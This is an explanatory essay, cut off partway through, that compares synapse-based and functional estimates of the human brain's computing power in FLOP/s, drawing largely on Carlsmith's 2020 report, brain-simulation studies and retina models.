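# Do functional and synapse-based estimates of the brain's computing power agree?

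## What it means to give the brain a figure in FLOP/s

Estimates of the human brain's computing power describe how fast a computer would have to run to do the brain's work. They go back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1958 arrived at 10^11 bits per second. Most recent ones use FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. The two main methods are synapse-based and functional. The synapse-based method counts the connections between brain cells and the signals that cross them. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do, and scales the machine's computing power up to the whole brain. Both methods often give figures between about 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, and this agreement can make the range seem more trustworthy.

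*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the fullest treatment of both methods. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, interviewed more than 30 experts. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted the figure to help forecast when advanced AI would arrive. The synapse-based method belongs to a wider family that he calls the "mechanistic method".

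### Neurons, synapses and FLOP/s

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. A neuron receives signals mainly through branching fibres called dendrites. These signals raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long, branching fibre called the axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals that cross a thin gap and change the voltage of the neuron on the other side. Modellers often represent the size of this change as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and neuroscientists think these changes underlie learning and memory.

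Brains also signal in ways that this sketch leaves out. Some chemicals diffuse past many neurons, some cells pass current directly to their neighbours, and glia, which are not neurons, also send signals.

*More than MACs* (2025), a comparison of brains with AI hardware, uses figures of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, an average of 0.7 spikes per second for each neuron, and 20 watts of power. The synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

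A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. The V100, a graphics processor that cost around $10,000 in 2020, performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. Estimates for the brain differ so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s spans four orders of magnitude, from a tenth of one V100's maximum speed to the combined maximum of a thousand V100s.

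Carlsmith assumes only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could perform the same tasks as the brain, however the brain does them. Describing the brain in FLOP/s therefore doesn't imply that neurons do arithmetic.

### Four questions behind one number

A sentence of the form "the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s" could be an answer to any of these:

- How many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software?
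- What is the smallest number that would do?
- What number is "equivalent" to the brain?
- How many FLOP/s would it take to simulate the brain's biology?

Carlsmith's report estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a machine to match the brain's performance on tasks. He defines a task by its inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, or reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and producing a competent review within a week. It doesn't matter how the machine produces the output or whether it is conscious. His main judgement, that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, answers only this question. Below, *sufficient compute* means an amount that is enough in this sense.

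Carlsmith uses an analogy to distinguish sufficient compute from the minimum. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists. If it is made of brick, you can count its bricks. If it is made of steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel. Either way, you might become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, and therefore that the minimum is no higher than 100,000. You still wouldn't know how much lower it might be, because whoever built the one bridge you studied may have been wasteful. To find the minimum, you would need a theory of the most efficient possible bridge.

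The brain's workings may be only indirect evidence of the minimum FLOP/s needed to match its performance. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells, inside a skull and on a small energy budget, and could never start again from scratch, so an engineer free of those limits might need far less computation. However, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, data about the brain would be fairly direct evidence of the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

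"Equivalent" is harder to define. We can't say how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge until we know whether to compare weight, load, lifespan or something else, and Carlsmith thinks the same holds for the brain. "Equivalent" could mean the FLOP/s needed to do the tasks by any method, which leads back to the minimum. It could mean that the machine must work the way the brain works, but he found no level of resemblance that wasn't arbitrary. It could also refer to systems that human engineers would manage to find, but then the answer depends on the future of AI research.

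Counting a machine's parts can give a badly wrong estimate of its computing power. The V100, a chip whose workings are fully understood, has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick, which gives 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip's real speed is 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high as a measure of what the chip can do, though it may be a reasonable estimate of the computing power needed to simulate every transistor.

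Some writers choose a figure by convention. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures the computing power of whole civilisations, sets one "brain-equivalent" at 10^16 FLOP/s. It presents this as a rough yardstick and does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind. Such a convention is harmless unless someone later cites it as a finding.

Simulating the brain's biology is a separate task, and the computing power it needs depends almost entirely on how much detail the modeller wants. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, cite a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and say that requirements remain radically uncertain because nobody knows which details a faithful copy needs. The same roadmap gives a figure of 10^43 FLOP/s for simulating the random behaviour of single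 molecules.

The largest simulations so far are at the low-compute end of this span. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, which sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or about 2.4×10^16 FLOP/s. This figure measures how fast the supercomputer was working, so it doesn't support the range people quote for the brain, even though it falls within it. The same model on a slower machine would give a lower figure and take longer to finish. The neurons are among the simplest that modellers use, and the synapses keep fixed strengths, so the model cannot learn. Feng and colleagues built it to study disorders such as epilepsy, and compared its firing patterns under healthy and epileptic conditions. It doesn't read, plan or recognise a face. Simulating every neuron therefore doesn't guarantee that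 a model can perform the brain's tasks, and a program might perform them without simulating anything like a neuron.

### The two methods in one line each

The synapse-based method multiplies three quantities:

**FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike**

The lower synapse count and the spike rate in *More than MACs*, with an allowance of one FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse, give 10^14 × 0.7 × 1, or 7×10^13 FLOP/s, a little less than one V100. Biologists can in principle measure the synapse count and the spike rate. The FLOP allowance is a judgement about how much arithmetic it takes to capture whatever matters when a spike arrives. The estimate also works only if the arithmetic for everything else, such as learning and each neuron's "decision" to fire, is small or fits inside that allowance.

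The functional method multiplies two:

**FLOP/s = cost of the machine × scaling factor**

A functional estimate starts with the computing power of a machine that does the work of a *matched region*, such as the retina. The estimator multiplies that figure by a *scaling factor* to get from the region to the whole brain. This factor can be based on mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. If a program needed 10^10 FLOP/s to do the job of a region that made up a thousandth of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain would be 10^13 FLOP/s.

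Both formulas estimate how much compute would be sufficient to do what the brain does, not the minimum needed. The synapse-based figure is sufficient if a model at that level of detail would behave like the brain. The functional figure is sufficient if the machine does what the matched brain region does and the rest of the brain needs about as much compute for its size.

### What the figure leaves out

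A computer can have plenty of FLOP/s and still be useless for a task if it lacks memory or bandwidth. Carlsmith explicitly sets this problem aside by assuming that the machine has as much memory as it needs and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy.

The assumption that memory is not a limit is a big one. If each synapse needs one byte to store its weight, the brain holds 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, and Carlsmith estimates that storing that much in on-chip memory would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. A single V100 has enough FLOP/s for the lower estimates of brain compute, but its on-chip memory is too small by more than three orders of magnitude.

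*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) places the bottleneck in large brain simulations in memory size, memory access and communication rather than computation. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), a model with 86 billion neurons running on 14,012 graphics processors took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. The nodes used have a combined peak of about 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s, and the run sustained roughly 1 per cent of that. Delivering a spike takes very little arithmetic but many reads from scattered places in memory. Feng and colleagues wrote a routine that recomputes synapses from a random seed whenever a spike needs them, because memory was scarcer than computing power. In a test on a small part of the brain, that routine and a compressed index together cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the baseline.

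The trend in hardware isn't much help either. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak FLOP/s has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold.

Simulating a brain takes the right software as well as enough computing power. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, and the models that Zanichelli and colleagues describe five years later reproduce only specific behaviours. A lack of computing power was not what held these projects back, since a single modern graphics processor can easily simulate 302 neurons.

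An AI system's software comes from training, which requires its own compute. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture. Training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. Brain compute, as used here, corresponds to the compute needed to run a finished system. Forecasters have to make further assumptions to estimate the compute needed to create one.

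### Why compare the methods at all

Each method depends on a step that nobody can currently check.

The synapse-based estimate depends on what the model leaves out. Counting low-level parts can give a figure that is too high, as the transistor example shows, or too low if the count misses something important. Better data might not settle what can be left out. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor whose every internal state they could observe and manipulate. The techniques revealed interesting structure but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

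The functional method avoids that problem because it does not require knowing how neurons work. It does assume that the machine matches the brain region it is compared with, and that the region is representative of the whole brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary of his findings, doubts both assumptions, because the retina is more specialised than the rest of the brain and changes less with experience, and the visual cortex does much more than the image classification that programs imitate.

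The two methods seem prone to different errors. A synapse-based estimate may be wrong about the amount of arithmetic in a synapse, while a functional estimate may be wrong about how much of the visual cortex an image classifier replaces. There is no obvious reason for these errors to have the same size or direction, so if the two methods still give similar figures, that might be some reason to trust both.

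Both methods estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, so their figures could differ a thousandfold and both be right. If 10^14 FLOP/s is enough, so is 10^17. The main concern is that such a figure is too low, and a second method can provide evidence that it isn't. Carlsmith gives the functional estimates less weight than the synapse-based ones, but he takes the functional estimates based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s isn't much too low.

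## The synapse-based range and how it is built

Carlsmith multiplies three estimates to get the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses across the brain each second. He then allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival. The synapse count and the firing rate each account for one of the range's four orders of magnitude, and the FLOP allowance accounts for the other two. Per synapse, the range is 0.1 to 100 FLOP/s, a quantity called the cost per synapse-second.

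The calculation rests on the argument that a process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that reproduces every cell's signalling can therefore leave out the rest of the chemistry. Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to model four things: the effect of a spike at a synapse, whether each neuron fires, learning, and any other kind of signalling.

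### How many spikes arrive

Most estimates of the synapse count assume 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for each of about 10^11 neurons, or 10^14 to 10^15 in total. Newer microscopy data fit the lower part of that range. In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues imaged about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex surgically removed from an epilepsy patient, and their software found 150 million synapses in it. Zanichelli and colleagues, who describe this work, put the volume of the human brain at about 1,200 cubic centimetres. At the sample's synapse density, a brain of that size would hold about 1.7×10^14 synapses. This estimate is crude because much of the brain is white matter, which has few synapses, and one fragment from one patient may not be typical. Zanichelli and colleagues say that surprisingly little is known about how many synapses neurons have in different parts of the human brain. Mouse data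 may also be misleading, because in one comparison primate neurons received two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than mouse neurons.

The firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, while recordings in living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10. Several well-known older estimates used high rates. Nick Bostrom used 100 spikes a second at each synapse for his 1998 estimate of 10^17 operations per second, and Ralph Merkle used 10 for his 1989 estimate of 10^16.

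Carlsmith gives most weight to an argument based on energy. Every spike lets ions cross the neuron's membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back, so the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex fire 0.16 times a second on average. With parameters that all tend to understate the energy a spike uses, his estimate rose only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 would use more than the whole body does.

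Direct recordings tend to show higher rates, but they may pick up active cells more often than quiet ones. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may overlook them. The research group AI Impacts used several kinds of evidence to estimate a rate of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which Carlsmith narrows to 0.1 to 1. The average of 0.7 in *More than MACs* is within his range.

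The top of the range may require more energy than the brain has available. Spikes use energy at the synapses they reach as well as in the neuron that fires, so a brain with 10^15 synapses might not be able to sustain one spike a second at each of them. Carlsmith raises this possibility but doesn't work it out.

### What one spike costs

On the simplest view of a synapse, each arriving spike takes one FLOP, because a computer can represent the spike by adding the synaptic weight to a running total for the receiving neuron. Artificial neural networks usually need two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition, because their inputs can take many values. A spike either happens or doesn't, so no multiplication is needed. The addition needn't be very precise either. One study put the information in a synapse's strength at 4.7 bits or more, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic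 would do, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. *More than MACs* treats a synapse similarly, as one multiplication, and calls the comparison "undoubtedly reductive".

The allowance of up to 100 FLOP covers some of what the simple view omits, plus some extra margin. A real synapse opens channels that let ions through for a while and then close, and the shape of that response can affect when the neuron fires. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who works on brain-inspired circuits, allotted 40 FLOP to this in 2010. Spikes also trigger the release of neurotransmitter only some of the time. A computer could probably imitate this with little computation by drawing a random number, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might control the randomness in more complicated ways.

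Sarpeshkar's estimate includes these allowances and comes close to the top of Carlsmith's range, though he meant it as a lower bound. He assumed 240 trillion synapses, each receiving 5 spikes a second, and about 50 FLOP per spike, including 10 for learning. That gives 6×10^16 FLOP/s.

### Firing decisions

The arithmetic for firing may not be negligible, even though there are at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons, because a model may have to keep updating a neuron's voltage even when no spike arrives. A simulation with steps of one millisecond updates each neuron 1,000 times a second, while each synapse receives at most about one spike in that time, so the more frequent updates roughly offset the smaller number of neurons.

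The cost then depends on the neuron model. Carlsmith uses these three as his low, middle and high values:

| Neuron model | Time-step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 1 ms | about 10^4 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 0.1 ms | about 10^6 | about 10^17 |

A ReLU, a function common in artificial neural networks, leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Eugene Izhikevich's model has two equations and can reproduce many firing patterns of real cells, such as bursts. The 1952 Hodgkin–Huxley model tracks the flow of sodium and potassium through channels in the membrane.

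The FLOP figures for the last two models come from a comparison that Izhikevich published in 2004. A newer estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues puts his model at 10 to 40 FLOP per millisecond in a coarse simulation, but at hundreds or thousands when the simulation needs smaller steps or more accuracy. At 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, the middle row of the table would rise to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same as Hodgkin–Huxley.

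Carlsmith thinks that the Hodgkin–Huxley model probably includes more detail than the brain's tasks require, partly because simpler models already predict spikes fairly well. One of them reproduced the timing of 96 per cent of the spikes of a more detailed simulated neuron to within two milliseconds. Real cells are harder to predict. Another simple model's spikes coincided with those of cortical neurons in a dish 50 per cent of the time, or 72 per cent after allowing for the cells' own inconsistency. Nobody knows how accurate such predictions have to be. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, pointed out that the standard scores don't take into account what a signal means, so a model could score well and still miss a tiger hiding in the bushes.

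Carlsmith regards dendrites as the largest uncertainty in this part of the estimate. They can combine inputs in non-linear ways and fire their own spikes, which in one set of recordings from live animals were five to ten times as frequent as spikes in the cell body. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic, suggested why dendrites might add little computation. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and a final non-linear step takes perhaps 10, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own non-linear step before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more non-linear steps than inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold.

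The argument works only if the model already processes every input at every time-step. Carlsmith's synaptic estimate counts computation only when a spike arrives. That total is much smaller, so adding 100 or 1,000 dendritic steps per neuron every millisecond could multiply the computation required by 100 or 1,000. He replies that many models of dendrites use fewer branches, and that a program might not need to compute them at every time-step.

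### Learning and other signals

The synapse-based range allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same as for synaptic transmission. Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train AI systems, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate synapse model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, which may help new memories form without erasing old ones, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Some changes are so slow that they should add very little. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appeared and disappeared over two weeks.

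All this assumes that learning happens mainly at synapses. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed, suggested that the brain might also tune its ion channels, which far outnumber synapses. Because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, Carlsmith ranks learning among the largest uncertainties in the method.

Carlsmith adds no computation for other kinds of signalling because he considers them mostly slower, rarer or less precise. For example, a neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of neuropeptides. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. Electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells, fit this reasoning least well because they are fast. A model may have to update them at every time-step, so they would need less computation than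 chemical synapses only if they were about 1,000 times rarer. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because experts treat their role as minor.

The budgets for synaptic transmission, firing and learning all have an upper end of 10^17 FLOP/s and a lower end of about 10^13 or less. Carlsmith says that his low and high values are "neither principled nor fully independent", so the three budgets don't confirm one another. He began with one FLOP per spike, saw that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover various complications, and noted which neuron and learning models fell within the same limits. Adding the three budgets would give 3×10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, but he thinks that such precision would be misleading. The older estimates by Merkle, Bostrom and others don't provide separate confirmation either, because they multiply the same quantities and would share any error in the approach.

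### What would raise the range

Counting operations only when spikes arrive keeps the range much lower. If a model has to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, it needs at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Many simulations work this way. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.1 milliseconds as the typical step, which would add another order of magnitude. They estimate that handling synapses only when spikes arrive would cut the requirement by a few orders of magnitude, though the reduction is smaller in dense networks with high firing rates. Carlsmith sees the computation needed to update idle synapses as an engineering problem and doubts that it reflects anything fundamental about what the brain does.

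Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the requirements of two designs for a simulated brain. The simpler one uses neurons that add up their inputs, leak charge and fire at a threshold. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley equations and includes changes in synaptic strength that last up to a few seconds. They conclude that a cluster like xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 chips have a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 FLOP/s, could run even a human-sized version that updates everything at each time-step. Neither design could form new memories, because both omit long-term changes at synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Carlsmith for their view that two to five compartments are often enough, so it isn't independent support for his range.

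Higher firing rates would also raise the range. An average of 10 spikes a second would lift the top to 10^18 FLOP/s, but Lennie's estimate would have to be too low by one or two orders of magnitude. The 14,012-GPU simulation used similar rates, 7 to 30 spikes a second in different runs, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes that every neuron fires at its physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. At 10^3 to 10^4 FLOP per spike, this gives 8.6×10^16 to 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s. The same formula would give about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s at Carlsmith's firing rates, so the high result comes entirely from assuming a level of activity that the brain could not fuel.

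Complexity inside single neurons could raise the figure much more. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron, given random inputs at its synapses. To do this accurately at each millisecond, they needed a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps for each millisecond of neuron activity, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, this comes to 2×10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

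This is evidence for high figures, but it measures how hard it is for one kind of network to imitate a neuron model. Beniaguev and colleagues thought that a smaller network might well imitate it as well. They also aimed to predict the voltage and each spike very precisely, which the brain's tasks may not require. And a system can be hard to predict without being able to compute much. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though nobody can use a hurricane to compute. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which a single living cortical neuron would be taught to do something their network could do, such as classify handwritten digits. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn this. If one did, it would be strong evidence against the simple models.

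Some of the highest figures come from people who want to copy a brain's inner workings as well as match its performance. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives a separate figure for each level of detail, starting at 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports that participants in a workshop on brain emulation found three levels most plausible, at 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The lowest figure is for a network of spiking neurons, and the highest is for the "metabolome", which includes the cell's chemistry. All three are above Carlsmith's range, though the participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Carlsmith also found the spiking-network figure inconsistent with the roadmap's own method, which would give 10^19 FLOP/s (10^15 synapses × 10 FLOP × 1,000 time-steps a second).

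Biologically detailed simulations are still much smaller than a human brain. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of a mouse's cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The human brain has more than 8,000 times as many neurons. The model ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with a peak of about 4×10^17 FLOP/s.

### What would lower it

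Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect a lower figure stronger than the reasons to expect a higher one. Neurons are noisy, so the brain may use a large group of them to represent a single quantity reliably, where a digital computer could use one number. Wärnberg and Kumar reported in 2017 that about ten variables are enough to describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If a program could work with those variables directly, a synapse count would greatly overstate the computation needed. However, even if a few variables can describe a network's activity, calculating what the network will do next may still take a lot of computation. Carlsmith didn't pursue the question, but says he would look into it first if he had more time.

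Researchers have already found simpler ways to compute what some small circuits do. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects, and the physical processes in its dendrites and cell body seem to carry out logarithms, multiplication and addition, which a computer can do directly. In crabs and their relatives, fairly simple models can reproduce the rhythms that about 30 neurons generate to move the stomach. Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, cautioned that some of its biological detail helps it move smoothly between different modes, which most models can't do.

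Computer chips show how large the error could be. Counting the V100's transistors overstates its speed by a factor of 200,000, and simulating a chip's parts is similarly wasteful. One group simulated the 6502, the early microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, transistor by transistor. The original ran at about a million cycles a second. The simulation ran at about a thousand, on a computer that ran at about a billion, so each simulated cycle took roughly a million of the computer's own. If counting synapses is like counting transistors, the range could be several orders of magnitude too high. But the comparison doesn't tell us how to correct it. Someone who didn't understand the V100 would have no reason to divide by 200,000 rather than by 20. They might also have chosen a level of description at which no model could do the chip's job.

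Carlsmith's estimate is meant to cover every task the brain can do, including neurosurgery and calligraphy, which is a reason to include the cerebellum. The very small number of people who live without one can have trouble controlling their movements, though in some reported cases their intelligence is little affected. The cerebellum contains about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, but leaving it out may lower the estimate by less than that share suggests, because it makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy.

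### Where neuroscientists disagree

Several experts Carlsmith interviewed were comfortable with simple models. Anthony Zador, for instance, thought that model neurons that just add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, or something like them, would capture what matters. Others thought that far more might be needed.

Eric Jonas said that active dendrites could conceivably require one to five orders of magnitude more computation than a neuron that simply adds its inputs. He is also unconvinced by arguments for limits on how much information a neuron can store, and thinks researchers are too quick to believe the brain does whatever is popular in machine learning. De Schutter objects that nobody can reliably measure how a neuron turns a given pattern of synaptic inputs into spikes, so it is hard to check which simplifications are safe. He thinks many of the common ones are just convention,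 and he expects evolution to have added complexity over time.

Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate *C. elegans*, warned that the success of simple models may be a selection effect, because the circuits neuroscientists have explained so far may be the ones simple enough to explain. Because so much is unknown, he would plan around the highest estimates, which he considers the most conservative.

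The sceptics give good reasons not to treat 10^17 FLOP/s as a ceiling, but they are less helpful in choosing another number. Carlsmith argues that being unable to rule out a high requirement doesn't make it the best guess. The range could be too low for many reasons, but their number is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. They tend to be right or wrong together, because if synapses do much more complex computation than the range assumes, dendrites probably do too. On the other hand, Carlsmith admits that the way he found his experts plausibly favoured people who expect lower requirements, so their sympathy for the range should count for less.

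Some recent papers still rely on Carlsmith's work or on similar counts. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his preferred figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives the spread in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17, and says that the low end counts only spikes crossing synapses, while dendrites and then slower chemical and glial signals add orders of magnitude. Carlsmith counts 10^13 to 10^15 spikes crossing synapses a second and adds nothing for the slower signals, so his FLOP/s range also reaches 10^17, but for different reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues think that only experiments can show how much detail a model needs. They propose starting with worms, fruit flies and larval zebrafish, whose brains are small enough for researchers to record the activity and map the wiring of the same animal.

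## The functional estimates and the figures they give

Most functional estimates compare a machine with the retina or the visual cortex. A few use hearing, speech, translation or the cerebellum. The estimates range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Those based on the retina include both the lowest and the highest figures, although neuroscientists understand the retina better than almost any other part of the brain.

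### The retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons, most of which detect light, and its output travels to the rest of the brain through about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treats each ganglion cell as a detector that watches one patch of the scene for edges or movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

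**10^6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 times a second = 10^9 calculations per second**

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec scales up his retina estimate of 10^9 calculations per second to 10^14 for the whole brain. An instruction isn't always a floating point operation, but the difference is small next to the other uncertainties. His estimate allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thinks is probably too few to simulate a real one. It assumes efficient programs that do the joint work of groups of about a thousand neurons. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled the retina estimate by neuron count instead and got 10^13.

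The retina does more than Moravec allowed for. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, adjusts to changes in light, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Researchers try to capture more of this behaviour by training artificial neural networks to predict the spikes that ganglion cells produce in response to natural scenes. Carlsmith bases estimates on two of these networks.

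Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues built the first, a three-layer network trained on recordings from salamander retinas. In 2019 they reported a correlation of more than 0.7 between its predictions and the real responses. The highest achievable correlation is about 0.8, because the retina's response varies between showings of the same film. The network needs about 2×10^10 FLOP/s, nearly all of it to process the image, so predicting the responses of extra cells adds little computation. Carlsmith supposes it could predict 2,500 cells, one for each pixel of its 50 × 50 input. That makes about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 for a million cells.

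Eleanor Batty and colleagues published the second model in 2017. It captures about 80 per cent of the explainable variance in the responses of primate cells. Carlsmith calculates that it uses 10^5 FLOP for each step of 0.83 milliseconds, or about 10^8 FLOP/s. He wasn't sure how many cells one copy of the model could cover, so he assumed one cell per copy, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

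Batty's network uses roughly a two-hundredth of the computation of Maheswaranathan's but gives the higher estimate, because Carlsmith divides its computation by one cell instead of 2,500. If it could serve ten cells, the two estimates would be about the same. The estimate from Maheswaranathan's network could also be too low. In a typical experiment that network predicted the responses of only 5 to 15 cells, and dividing its computation by ten would give 2×10^15 FLOP/s for the retina, 200 times the figure Carlsmith uses. He says he has no clear grip on how to choose the number of cells.

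Carlsmith then scales all three estimates up to the whole brain in several ways:

| Basis for scaling | Scaling factor | From Moravec (10^9) | From Maheswaranathan (10^13) | From Batty (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3–10^4 | 10^12–10^13 | 10^16–10^17 | 10^17–10^18 |
| Energy use | 4×10^3 | 4×10^12 | 4×10^16 | 4×10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4×10^3–10^5 | 4×10^12–10^14 | 4×10^16–10^18 | 4×10^17–10^19 |
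| Synapses | 10^5–10^6 | 10^14–10^15 | 10^18–10^19 | 10^19–10^20 |

The lowest and highest figures are eight orders of magnitude apart. The factor used to scale from the retina to the whole brain accounts for up to three of these. Part of that difference comes from the retina's assumed weight, which Moravec put at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4 grams. The rest comes from disagreement over which measure best tracks computation. Moravec preferred mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting neurons would overstate the retina's share of the brain. Anders Sandberg objected that different tissues have different structures and constraints, and preferred to count neurons. Scaling by synapses gives the highest results, and it uses the same synapse count that the synapse-based method starts from.

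The other four or five orders of magnitude come from what the machine has to do. An edge detector only has to detect whether there is an edge. A network that predicts spikes has to reproduce when each cell fires, within windows of 10 milliseconds or less, whether or not the rest of the brain uses that timing. Carlsmith thinks this difference explains part of the gap. He finds it surprising that the functions Moravec left out could multiply the computation required by 10,000 or more, especially as Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts he interviewed, expected the robot vision figures to be accurate.

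Other evidence also suggests that the networks use more computation than the retina's job requires. Maheswaranathan's network uses 2×10^10 FLOP/s to process a small black-and-white image. An image classifier can process ten much larger colour images a second, and identify what is in them, with half the computation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister, who studies the retina at Caltech, says that compact "point neuron" models, which ignore a cell's shape, predict the retina's output well. He thinks a working model would need at most one of these per cell. If each took 10^4 FLOP/s, the figure for the Izhikevich model in Carlsmith's table of neuron models, 10^8 cells would need 10^12 FLOP/s. That is a tenth of the lower network figure, and Meister expects that a program could reduce this further by treating similar cells as a group. Sarpeshkar's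 estimate for the retina is lower again, at 10^10 FLOP/s or more, based on one multiplication at each of a billion synapses 12 times a second.

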